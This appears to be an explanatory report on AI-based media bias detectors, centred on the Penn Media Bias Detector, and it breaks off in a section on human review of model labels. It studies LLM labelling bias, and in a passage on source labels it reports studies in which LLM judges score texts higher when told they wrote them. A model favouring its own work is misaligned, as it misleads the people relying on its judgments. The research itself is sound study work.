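Haider and colleagues do not score articles for bias because there is generally no agreed unbiased version for comparison. Tone and lean are easier to judge from the text alone. Two readers who disagree about the Millbrook fare rise could still agree that a report on it is negative and critical of the council. The researchers define lean as how far an article aligns, openly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of Republicans or Democrats. They look for patterns that may indicate bias by comparing publishers with one another or one publisher with its own past.

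PennMAP, the lab's media project, says on the site that some bias is inevitable because every news organization must choose what to report. It also says that it does not try to rank publications by bias. Duncan Watts, who leads the lab, told Scheffler (2024) that the goal was "not to adjudicate what is true or even who is more biased."

This restraint is sensible but hard to keep up. The site has "bias detector" in its name and colors coverage on a scale from Democrat to Republican. In *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) surveyed news consumers on how much they trusted the site's "media bias labels." Many visitors will probably read a strong lean as a finding of bias.

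A score near zero can also mislead. The researchers acknowledge that the tool cannot detect false balance within an article, where a writer presents unequally supported claims as equals. Suppose audited accounts show a gap in the Millbrook transit budget and a lone blogger denies it. A report that gave each side half the space might score close to zero for both lean and tone, but it would mislead readers about the evidence.

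### From homepage to labels

The software takes a snapshot of each publisher's homepage five times a day, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern Time. The project started with ten publishers, including *The Guardian*, the *New York Times*, Fox News and Breitbart, and added 11 more in May 2025. The software ranks the articles on each page by prominence, using their distance from the top and the size of their headlines and any pictures. It collects the top 30 but labels only the top 20, to save money. It skips videos, podcasts and photo galleries, removes advertisements and duplicates, and sends the remaining text to the model.

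This method records what a publisher chose to display, which is useful for studying selection bias. It misses stories that are deep inside a website or that appear on the homepage only between snapshots.

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Topic of the article | One of 33 topics and one of 162 subtopics |
| Lean of the article and, separately, of its headline | −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican) |
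| Tone of the article and, separately, of its headline | −5 (negative) to +5 (positive) |
| Type of article | News report, news analysis or opinion |
| Type of sentence | Fact, opinion, borderline, quote or other |
| Tone of the sentence | Positive, negative or neutral |
| Focus of the sentence (the party it refers to) | Democrat, Republican, both or neither |

The team based the topic list on its own hand-coding of *New York Times* and *Washington Post* front pages in 2022, then expanded it with the model's suggestions. Each article gets only one topic, even when several would fit.

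The model writes a short analysis of each article before scoring its lean and tone, which makes the scores more consistent and gives people something to check. The instructions do not name the publisher. The model sees the whole article when it labels sentences, because a single sentence may not show whom it refers to. A "fact" is any sentence in the form of a factual claim, and nobody checks whether it is true. The team does not score single sentences for lean because those ratings appeared unreliable. The model also extracts each direct quotation, with the speaker's name, job and affiliation where the article gives them.

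The software then groups articles about the same event. It turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every pair from that day. It links pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 and treats any linked group of three or more articles as an event. GPT-4o then uses the headlines to add articles that this step missed and remove any that do not belong. Within each event, the software groups factual sentences that closely match and summarizes each group, so users can see which publishers reported a given fact.

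If several papers covered the Millbrook vote and only one left out the budget gap, a user of the detector could spot the omission. If every paper left it out, the tool would have no coverage of the gap to compare against. The topic list can also miss issues that no outlet covers, because the team adds topics when they appear in the news.

People check a random sample of the labels every day. According to an earlier version of the paper, also titled *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025), annotators see the model's topic labels for about 150 articles a day and correct any they consider wrong. In June 2025 they accepted 86.5% of the topics and 83.1% of the subtopics. If accuracy falls too low, the team revises the topic list or the model's instructions. The daily checks cover only topics, and the team tested lean and tone just once. If the parties changed their positions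 and GPT-4o's standard for a "Republican" view went out of date, the daily checks would probably not reveal it.

### Testing the labels against people

For the 2025 version, annotators saw the model's lean and tone ratings before giving their own. They agreed or somewhat agreed with its analysis of lean for 86% of articles. The researchers acknowledged that seeing the model's ratings first could have made annotators more likely to agree with them. For the published paper, they had people label everything from scratch.

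Three doctoral students in communication rated the same 50 articles for lean, tone and type. Three annotators also labeled each of the other samples. The table shows the average agreement between pairs of people and between the model and each person, measured by correlation for lean and tone and by Cohen's kappa for the rest.

| Label | Sample | Between people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
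| Article lean | 50 articles | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Article tone | 50 articles | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Article type | 50 articles | 0.518 | 0.577 |
| Topic | 512 articles | 0.668 | 0.649 |
| Subtopic | 243 articles | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| Sentence type | 1,011 sentences | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| Sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | 0.494 | 0.508 |
| Sentence focus | 1,011 sentences | 0.731 | 0.685 |
| Event | One day's headlines | 0.922 | 0.922 |

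The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can stand in for annotators like these. Its slightly higher agreement on lean does not mean it judged the articles better than the students did, because a rater whose scores stay close to the group's average will usually agree with each member more than the members agree with one another.

Fifty articles is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's correlation on lean runs from 0.682 to 0.890. The researchers picked two articles from each of 25 combinations of lean and tone, so strongly partisan pieces were as common as mild ones. Raters can easily tell a fierce attack on one party from a fierce attack on the other, so a sample with many such articles produces a high correlation. The correlation would probably be lower for an ordinary day's news, which has more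 articles near the middle of the scale.

The correlation would still be 0.800 if GPT-4o placed every article one point closer to the Democrats. The paper's main text does not give the average difference between the model's scores and the students', which would reveal such a shift. The three students might also share a bias, since they are at the same stage of training in the same field. Haider and colleagues accept that both GPT-4o's ratings and people's may be biased, and that a right-leaning rater might score an article's lean differently from a left-leaning one.

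The lean scores may be unreliable because the model associates some topics with a party, whatever the article argues. Wang and colleagues found from the model's explanations that it links climate change and women's healthcare to Democrats, and immigration and crime to Republicans. One of the students who reviewed its work for the 2025 version noticed that articles unrelated to politics sometimes received a lean. A publisher that runs many plain reports about the border may therefore score as more Republican than its writing alone would justify. That could be a reasonable way to measure the publisher's priorities, but it combines selection bias and framing bias in one number.

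The researchers call the model's agreement with people "statistically indistinguishable" from agreement among people because the confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, particularly when a small sample makes them wide. A formal equivalence test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance. On sentence focus, the interval is 0.701 to 0.761 for people and 0.653 to 0.717 for the model. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the gap at about two standard errors, which researchers usually treat as significant. The model is probably a little worse than a person at identifying which party a sentence refers to.

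The subtopic test used only the 243 articles for which the model and all three annotators had chosen the same topic, which left out the hardest cases. On the other 269 articles, more than half the sample, at least one of the four disagreed. Because the researchers sampled the topics about equally, chance agreement is only around 3%, and a kappa of 0.649 means the model and a person chose the same topic roughly two-thirds of the time. That is well below the 86.5% that annotators accepted in the daily checks. Rare topics may be harder to label. Many articles also have more than one reasonable topic. For example, a story about US involvement in a foreign conflict could count as foreign policy or as war, and annotators who see a reasonable label first have little reason to change it.

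To test the model's consistency, the researchers ran the same instructions five times on 50 articles. The runs correlated at 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone. The lean score was identical in all five runs for 35 articles, and the tone score for 37. Random variation between runs is therefore small, but a model with a consistent bias could do just as well on this test. The test also didn't measure the effect of rewording the instructions, and the definitions experiment by Wessel and colleagues showed how much an LLM's ratings can shift when the concept changes.

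The team did not compare GPT-4o with models from other companies. The researchers warn that they may have to switch models if OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, which would make older and newer labels less comparable. A publisher's coverage could then appear to move left or right when only the model had changed, unless the team relabeled the older articles.

### Findings from 140,000 articles

The clearest benefit is the scale of the data. The students who labeled BABE managed about 40 sentences an hour, roughly the length of one article in the sentence test. At that pace, one person working full time would need some 70 years to label every sentence in the 2024 collection. Haider and colleagues correctly argue that random mistakes matter less across thousands of articles, but averaging does not remove mistakes that all point in the same direction. The reliability of each finding therefore depends on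 which labels it uses and how they might be wrong.

The ten publishers ran more than four times as many articles about the presidential "horse race" (who was ahead, and by what strategy) as about all policy subjects combined. This finding relies on topic labels, not lean. The true numbers would be equal only if the model had mislabeled policy articles as horse-race articles so often that they made up more than a third of that category, with no mistakes in the other direction. That is unlikely, so the imbalance is almost certainly real.

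The exact ratio is less certain. In the 2025 version, Haider and colleagues counted over 8,000 horse-race articles and 3,000 policy articles for the same publishers and year, which is less than three to one. Between the two versions, the team reduced its list of subtopics from 194 to 162, and the total number of articles fell from over 150,000 to over 140,000. These changes probably explain part of the difference in the ratio. An article about how voters are responding to a candidate's tax plan could count as either horse-race or policy coverage, but each article is assigned only one topic.

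Dolan (2026), in *Study finds media coverage of the 2024 presidential race favored political spectacle*, reports similar findings from a separate study, in which a team led by Ayse Lokmanoglu of Boston University analyzed 37,321 articles from five newspapers. Their software, which did not use an LLM, grouped articles by words that often appear together. Campaign coverage rose sharply as the race went on, while coverage of domestic policy declined. Three of the five newspapers are also in the Penn data, so the two studies share some material. Lokmanoglu's team also selected only articles that named a candidate near the top, which would have excluded some policy coverage. Neither study shows how much policy coverage voters should have had.

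The model rated headlines as slightly more Republican than the articles beneath them. The gap was largest in business and economic news, where the articles were fairly neutral. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic and the headlines were about neutral. If this is right, it matters a great deal because many people see only the headline.

This result depends heavily on the lean labels, and none of the tests comparing the model with people covered headlines. The instructions also differed slightly, because the model received the article's topic along with the headline. Since headlines contain only a few words, the model may have relied more on its associations between topics and parties.

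The researchers argue that the brevity of headlines cannot explain the gap, because average tone shows no similar shift. But the average could hide an effect of brevity. Headlines on cheerful subjects such as sports were less positive than the articles, while those on grim subjects were about as negative or slightly less so. Both patterns would occur if the model gave milder scores to shorter texts, and they would partly cancel out in the average. The same tendency would make headlines on slightly Democratic political articles score as neutral. It would not explain the business headlines, which scored further from neutral than the articles. The finding is promising, and a panel of politically mixed annotators could test it on a few hundred headlines.

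The detector's average lean scores put the ten publishers in much the same order as two earlier studies, one based on what Facebook users shared and the other on crowdworkers' ratings. The scores account for 95% and 98% of the variation in the earlier results. Most reasonable measures would do well on this test, because it covers only ten publishers, including some as far apart as HuffPost and Breitbart. The detector's advantage over a fixed rating is that it shows differences within each publisher. For example, the *New York Times* leaned left on the environment and was relatively neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned right on both.

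A uniform shift in the model's scores would not affect comparisons of this kind, but it would undermine claims about which publishers are neutral. The *Wall Street Journal* ranked as the most neutral of the ten, which the researchers attribute partly to its heavy coverage of business. If the model's zero were half a point off, a different publisher might take that place. Such a shift would also undermine the finding that most news is negative, but not the finding that politics is more negative than sports.

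Left-leaning publishers wrote more about Republicans, and right-leaning publishers wrote more about Democrats. In the 2025 version, the researchers presented this finding under a heading that said the media attacks the opposition more than it defends its own side. Their claim in the published paper is more cautious, because the focus label counts praise and criticism alike. The pattern fits a habit of attacking opponents, but the researchers would need to measure the tone of the mentions to establish that.

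### The user study

Wang and colleagues tested the site on two groups. The first group had 13 journalists and researchers in communication or political science, recruited through personal contacts. Each chose two publishers and spent ten minutes assessing their bias with any existing tools, then ten minutes doing the same with the Penn site. Eleven completed both tasks and rated each method on nine measures, including whether it made them more aware of bias and whether it made them think critically.

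The ratings barely differed, except that the experts found the Penn site more useful for comparing publishers numerically. They also found it slightly more work to use. The sample was too small to reveal modest benefits, and everyone used the Penn site second, after spending ten minutes on the same question. In interviews, the experts praised the detail and suggested using the site in media-literacy classes. One had noticed that on a day in August 2024, the site showed 33 articles about the Democratic convention and seven about negotiations for a ceasefire in Gaza. But several journalists thought the tool was meant for somebody else. One, who had worked for a news aggregator, already had a method for judging bias.

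The second group was 150 US news consumers, about equally divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They answered questions about news coverage, looked up the answers on the site, explored it for five minutes and then answered again.

| Answer (out of 150 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The *Wall Street Journal*'s economic coverage was neutral | About 37 | 101 |
| Fox News covered Joe Biden's age more than the *New York Times* did | 107 | 127 |
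| News about disasters is usually negative | 80 | 105 |
| News about the economy is usually negative | 104 | 61 |
| News about health is usually negative | 51 | 22 |

Participants learned what the site displayed, but whether it was true depends on the label. The question about Biden's age is close to a simple count, so the new answers are probably better than the old ones. The *Wall Street Journal* answer relies on GPT-4o's standard for neutrality, which the survey treated as correct. One participant concluded that the newspaper "really does seem to have the most balanced takes on business matters," but a lean score near zero cannot support that judgment about fairness.

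The exercise did not significantly change participants' general views on selection and framing bias, which the researchers expected after such a short session. Of the 150 participants, 109 thought using the site over time would definitely or possibly change their views, but nobody has yet followed users long enough to find out. The study also did not test whether people went on to read a wider range of news or became better at spotting slant on their own.

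About half of the participants trusted the labels "mostly," and another third "somewhat." Learning that an AI had produced the labels made no difference on average, but learning that people checked them raised trust. At that stage, the checkers saw the model's answers before reviewing them. Wang and colleagues chose this method deliberately, arguing that reasonable people often disagree and that a label need only be sensible. The method can catch obvious errors, but participants may have imagined a stricter check. Many participants also asked about the political leanings of the team that built the tool, and experts wanted to see the articles behind each label. In the version they tested, the page of daily events linked to articles but the page showing lean and tone did not, which made it hard for a reader or publisher to challenge a doubtful score.

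### Who uses it now

The site was still running in October 2026, when *New Tools to Audit LLMs and Study the Media*, a newsletter from Penn MEDIATED, a university center on media and democracy, announced the release of the 2024 data and the code. The newsletter describes the tool as intended for researchers, journalists and the public, but gives no user numbers and names no newsroom that uses it. The best-documented users are the researchers who built it. For example, Watts told Walsh in *A Signal Through the Noise* that the tool showed certain publishers had ignored subjects such as tariffs and protests during Donald Trump's first 100 days back in office.

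The released data may be more useful to outside researchers than the website. They could measure the average gap between GPT-4o's lean scores and the students', or relabel a sample of headlines with a different model to see whether the headlines still lean more Republican than their articles.

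## Experiments on whether the detectors are themselves biased

A detector's scores can correlate closely with people's ratings and still be biased toward one side. To find this bias, researchers have to check whether the detector's errors favor one side, or alter one feature of a text and see whether the score changes. The best test depends on where the bias comes from.

| Source of slant | Example | Experiment that would reveal it |
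|---|---|---|
| Training text | One party's name appears more often near words for wrongdoing | Exchange party names in identical texts, using a model that has had no later tuning |
| Annotators' judgments | A mostly left-leaning group passes loaded words about the right | Train one model on left-leaning annotators' labels and another on right-leaning annotators', then compare them on the same articles |
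| Later tuning | Developers reward cautious answers, so the model calls partisan articles neutral | Give the same articles to the model before and after tuning |
| Prompt | The instruction names the outlet or always lists "left" first | Keep the article and change the order, wording or source |
| Shortcuts | The detector flags any sentence containing "socialism" | Add the word to neutral sentences and remove it from biased ones |

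Most studies test finished models, so they can detect a slant but rarely trace its origin. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three LLMs were biased toward neutral labels when judging tweets about abortion, with all four prompts tested. The researchers associate such errors with later tuning but do not claim that tuning caused them. The test covered only 280 tweets on one topic.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar items were. The answers shifted with the order of the items in the prompt and the labels attached to them. Telling the models that both were random did not prevent this. A careful user would therefore have to vary the order and average the results.

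### Comparing LLM labels with human labels

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, tested whether an LLM's mistakes lean toward one political side. They asked GPT-3.5 to label articles from two datasets as left, right, center or uncertain. FlipBias has 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one left, one right and one center. ABP has more than 30,000 articles.

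GPT-3.5 labeled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles in FlipBias "center," about six percentage points more than for right-leaning articles. The gap was in the same direction on ABP. The researchers conclude that the model leans left, because it tends to treat left-leaning articles as normal.

That reading is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Left-leaning articles in FlipBias were longer, and the researchers noticed that their slant usually appeared late in the text, which may have made it harder to spot. The human labels could also be biased. Lin and colleagues treat them as unbiased for the test but acknowledge that they may not be.

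The model's general failure to detect slant was a much bigger problem. It labeled only 15% of the left and right articles as leaning either way. The researchers tried to remove the political gap with prompts and fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples).

| Version of GPT-3.5, on FlipBias | Left articles called center, minus right articles called center | Center articles called right, minus those called left | Leaning articles caught | F1 |
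|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 points | 1 point | 15% | 0.26 |
| Told to be unbiased | 1 point | 0 points | 7% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned on left articles only | 0 points | −100 points | 100% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on an equal mix | 0 points | −68 points | 90% | 0.78 |

Instructing the model to be unbiased, which Lin and colleagues describe as easy and effective, shrank the gap, but the model also detected fewer than half as many leaning articles as before. A smaller gap alone doesn't show that a detector has improved, because one that labeled every article "center" would have no gap.

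Fine-tuning had the opposite problem. After training on left-leaning articles alone, the model labeled every center article left-leaning, yet it had the highest F1 score in the table, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen the most slanted version. The score could be this high because two-thirds of the articles in FlipBias lean left or right, so flagging every article gives 67% precision and perfect recall.

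GPT-4 detected 30% of the leaning articles, twice as many as GPT-3.5. The open model Mistral tended to err toward the right. Because all these models are now several generations old, the results are more useful as a guide to testing than as a description of current LLMs.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) shows that an LLM can exaggerate a pattern in human judgments. Chatterjee used 9,830 articles that AllSides's experts had labeled left, center or right. She measured the effect of more favorable coverage of a topic on an article's label, counting a move of one category, such as center to right, as 1. The table compares articles at the 25th and 75th percentiles of favorability toward Donald Trump.

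| Source of the label | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

Without fine-tuning, both LLMs reacted about twice as strongly as the experts, so they would be more likely to label a plain report of good news for Trump as "right". Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o mini close to the experts and raised its macro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.72, but the model would also pick up any slant in AllSides's labels.

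The comparison has two weaknesses. Llama also supplied the favorability scores, which may have inflated its result. Chatterjee compared different articles, not edited versions of the same ones, so other features of the pro-Trump articles could explain part of the shift.

### Why agreement falls when bias is implicit

Banik and colleagues compared models with people on a harder task, using headlines and Facebook posts from October 2023 to January 2024 about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Three researchers sorted the texts into seven categories, including "biased against Israel," "biased against Palestine" and "unbiased," and agreed well with one another (kappa 0.65 to 0.68).

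GPT-5, with no training on these labels, matched the human label 55% of the time (kappa 0.34). A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the labels matched them 77% of the time, although on a different set of posts. Training on the annotators' decisions therefore seems to help a great deal, even for a much smaller model.

Both models did better when the bias was explicit. The errors on subtler texts fell into a few patterns:

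- **Loaded words.** RoBERTa labeled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, though the sentence mentions no Palestinians.
- **Quotations.** It treated a headline reporting what Benjamin Netanyahu had said as the outlet's own opinion.
- **Criticism of a policy.** It labeled "Gaza, a ground offensive doomed to failure?" as biased against Israel, while the researchers read it as a question about strategy.
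- **Uncertainty.** GPT-5 tended to answer "unbiased" when a text was ambiguous.

Banik and colleagues conclude that the models mostly detect positive or negative language near a named group, whereas people consider who is speaking, what the text emphasizes and what it leaves out. The examples fit that explanation, but the researchers chose them after seeing the errors. A stronger test would take one sentence and change only the speaker, or only the loaded word.

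The paper reports that clearer instructions, in the form of definitions, substantially improved GPT-5's agreement, but its only figures for that comparison show accuracy falling from 68% to 63%. These figures are weak evidence either way because they come from small samples made up mostly of unbiased or unclear posts, and kappa was below 0.1 in both cases.

The errors were also uneven. An older RoBERTa model, given definitions but no training on the labels, missed more than half of the posts that people considered biased against Palestine and 42% of those they considered biased against Israel. A media monitor relying on it would undercount both kinds of bias, but bias against Palestine more. The model could be slanted, or one set of posts could have been subtler than the other.

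### Shortcuts in trained classifiers

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may have little to do with bias. In an extreme example from *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a simple program could perfectly sort all 44,898 articles in a widely used collection of real and fake news from their subject tags alone. Removing duplicates and source tags lowered the score of a program that did read the text by only about one point, because the real and fake articles also differed in general style. Deleting a few obvious cues is therefore not enough. The Reuters sentences in MBIC pose a similar risk.

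Detectors may also use political terms as a shortcut. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, trained a classifier on BABE and compared it with an earlier one, DA-RoBERTa. They report that DA-RoBERTa wrongly flagged a neutral sentence because it relied on the phrase "Democratic socialism," while their own classifier relied on the context and did not flag the sentence.

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) compared the same two classifiers on BABE and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. DA-RoBERTa produced 63% fewer false positives, and its decisions were easier to interpret. The study used SHAP, which estimates how much each word raises or lowers a model's score. In one classifier, the words that led to false positives had a stronger effect than those that led to correct flags, so a strong effect did not mean that a flag was correct. Both classifiers also mistakenly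 flagged emotional or evaluative language as biased.

The second study is better evidence about false positives because it counted them, while Ghosh and colleagues gave an example. Their example also relied on attention weights, which show the words a model draws on most but do not prove that those words caused the verdict. Replacing "Democratic socialism" with "fiscal conservatism" and rerunning the sentence would be a simple check.

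LLMs also take shortcuts and can mistake ordinary attribution for bias. *BAIT* (2026) tested six LLMs on finding news passages that could trigger cognitive biases in readers, such as undue trust in authority. All six marked a sentence that simply attributed a fact to a public health agency. More than half of the passages they marked for authority bias came from articles in which annotators had found none. A detector that makes this mistake would penalize reporters for naming their sources.

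### Swap tests

A swap test exchanges the names of two parties and leaves everything else alone. Suppose a news report begins:

"Democrats on the Millbrook council rammed through a punishing fare hike on Tuesday, ignoring Republican objections."

In the swapped version, Republicans ram through the fare hike and ignore Democratic objections. Two hypothetical detectors score both versions for loaded wording, from 0 to 1, and for lean, from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican).

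| | Loaded wording, original | Loaded wording, swapped | Lean, original | Lean, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 0.80 | +2 | −2 |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 0.55 | +2 | −1 |

Detector A treats the parties equally. When they are swapped in the story, its score for loaded wording stays the same, and its lean score changes sign but not size. Detector B gives loaded wording a lower score when it is about Republicans. Its two lean scores should average zero, but they average +0.5, so it places this story half a point too close to the Republican end.

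One pair of articles is weak evidence. If the average typically varies by about one point from pair to pair, a researcher would need around 100 pairs to estimate the slant to within 0.2 points.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attributed each one to four parties in turn, or to none. Four LLMs, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, then judged whether each statement was positive, neutral or negative about immigration.

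| Party named | Change in share of "positive" labels |
|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | +6.7 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points |

The center-right People's Party label also made the LLMs' ratings slightly more negative. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders had reacted only to the Green and Freedom Party labels, and less strongly than the LLMs. Under a statistical model like the one used for the human coders, the Green label raised positive ratings by 46 points for LLMs and 22 for people. The size of the effect depends on the method of calculation, but the direction stays the same.

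Individual politicians' names have a similar effect. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven models to judge the sentiment toward the person named. The models were more positive toward left-wing politicians and more negative toward far-right ones. Larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with fictional ones made the results somewhat more reliable.

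### When unequal scores are defensible

A party's name can carry information. One of the Austrian statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." A reader who knows the parties' records could reasonably expect the Greens and the Freedom Party to mean different things by it. Ignoring the name would be a mistake when predicting what a party will do, but the name should make no difference when judging the wording alone.

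The same distinction applies to Millbrook. "Rammed through" is loaded whichever party it describes, so Detector B's unequal scores for wording are unjustified. Unequal scores for selection bias, however, can be justified. Suppose the Democrats had promised to freeze fares and the Republicans had not. Omitting the promise would protect the Democrats in the original report, but the swapped report would have no such promise to omit. Swapping the names in a true story can also make it false, and a detector that considers accuracy should then score the two versions differently.

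Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing the events and adding a third version with fictional parties. They can also ask a politically mixed group of people to rate the two versions that name real parties. If the gap between the detector's scores is much larger than the gap between the people's, the detector is probably relying too heavily on the party name. Equal gaps would be only weak evidence that the detector is unbiased, because people also use party names as a shortcut.

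### Naming the author

Telling an LLM who wrote a text can change its judgment even more. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral on 4,800 short statements about 24 political, social and health topics. Each model rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. In one, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it named an LLM as the author or described the author as "a person," sometimes from China, France or the United States.

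In a preprint by Germani and Spitale, four models' average agreement with statements was usually above 90% when no author was given, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered average agreement for all four models, with DeepSeek's falling by about 6 points overall. On international relations, DeepSeek's fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by less than 3, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

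Some individual ratings dropped sharply when the stated author changed. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China." Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

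Germani and Spitale argue that the models seem to have assumed that a person shares their government's position and marked down statements that did not fit, rather than expressing hostility toward Chinese people. This explains why the effect was strongest on Taiwan and Ukraine and absent on the environment. It also suggests that the models partly misunderstood the task, judging whether the statement suited its author instead of whether they agreed with it. The ratings are still unfair, and dissidents would suffer most from them.

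These ratings measured agreement, so the effect may differ in size for ratings of media bias. It is safest to remove the byline and the outlet before a media-bias detector rates a text, and the Penn team does remove publishers' names. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests running each text both with and without its source to see whether the source changes the rating.

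Later studies of newer models have found smaller effects, but none of those below repeats the nationality test on political statements. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents. He changed only the filename, which he included in the prompt. On average, a file "from Chen" scored at most 0.05 points out of 10 lower than the same file "from Sergey." But a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and the documents covered subjects such as chess and economics.

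Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that source labels affected people more than LLMs. They showed 505 people comments on news stories, either unlabelled or labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. People rated illogical comments 3.35 out of 5 for logic when the label said "human," compared with 2.40 when there was no label. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels. The researchers deliberately chose fairly neutral topics, where an LLM has little reason to guess at the commenter's politics.

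LLMs may also rate work higher when it is labeled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), average scores were about 4.9 when the label named the judge as the author and 4.5 when it named another author. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a smaller gap of about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale across 40 model versions. A newsroom that uses one LLM both to draft and to check its articles should not mention in the prompt that the LLM wrote them.

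### Correcting a known slant

Defenders of automated detectors can reply that a slant does little harm if its size is known. A bathroom scale that always reads two pounds heavy is still useful. In the simplest case, a detector's score has three parts:

score = shift + (stretch × true lean) + random error

Swap tests can estimate the shift, which users then subtract from the scores. Chatterjee's results suggest that some LLMs also stretch the scale by reacting too strongly to favorable coverage of a politician. Correcting the stretch requires articles with trusted labels, and the corrected scores cannot be fairer than those labels.

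This approach works best for comparing large groups of similar articles using the same model and prompt. Such comparisons may not need a correction. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four LLMs rate the political bias of articles in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, although they differed greatly in how often they called an article neutral.

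However, even comparisons can depend on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated an earlier study of whether Russian news credits Vladimir Putin with good economic news more than it blames him for bad. Its estimates varied widely depending on which LLM supplied the labels. Anyone who switches models therefore needs to measure the slant again.

The slant can also vary by topic. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 appeared to lean left on some topics and right on others, particularly coverage of the Trump administration. Many of these topics had fewer than 100 articles, so some of the variation was probably chance. But if any of the variation was real, applying one correction to all topics would make some scores worse.

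Popov's results show that correcting for a detector's average bias can make the bias worse for a single document. On average, Gemini scored files "from Chen" 0.05 points lower than files "from Sergey." Adding 0.05 to the Chen scores would remove that average difference, but Gemini scored one exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name, and the correction would widen that gap. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, consistent effects made up about 63% of the label-related variation for GPT and Gemini but only 18% for Claude, so subtracting Claude's average bias would leave most of its label-related variation in place.

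Correcting a detector's labels can't recover information that the labels leave out. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled thousands of articles "center", and the label doesn't show which ones it misjudged. An average correction may be good enough for a researcher studying a year of coverage, but if a reporter disputes a single flag, somebody needs to read the article.

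## Experiments on people checking and correcting machine labels

People can correct a detector by writing the reference labels that developers use to train and test it, reviewing its outputs one at a time, or auditing a random sample of them. A newsroom that advertises a "human in the loop" could mean any of these three, and the evidence for each is very different.

### People as the source of reference labels

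Human labels are the usual standard for media bias, but people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from their words, annotators labeled more than 10,000 texts. An expert later relabeled texts on which the annotators and an LLM had disagreed. Measured against the expert's labels, the annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels. But their recall was often only about 0.5, meaning they missed around half the cases. People probably miss fewer cases in general, because these texts were disputed.

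In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question whether human labels should take priority. The three, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 LLMs the same instructions. Recent LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The LLMs disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and LLMs.

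The researchers conclude that disagreement between an LLM and a person often comes from an ambiguous text or rule, which is a good reason to check the instructions before assuming the model is wrong. However, people and LLMs may still make the same errors, and three students from one university are a narrow standard for comparison.

Human labels may also help readers directly. In *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), people first read articles with biased passages marked, then looked for bias in unmarked articles on new topics. Compared with a control group, human markings improved their detection by 0.42 standard deviations and AI markings by 0.23. The gap between the two is only suggestive because each was compared with the control group, not with the other.

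### Reviewing a model's suggestions

People who review a suggested label can anchor on it, meaning they stay close to the first answer they see. Reviewing looks easier than labelling from scratch, though, and seems to leave the person in charge.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a machine's suggested labels affects people's labeling, using 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism." Five people labeled each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

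| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
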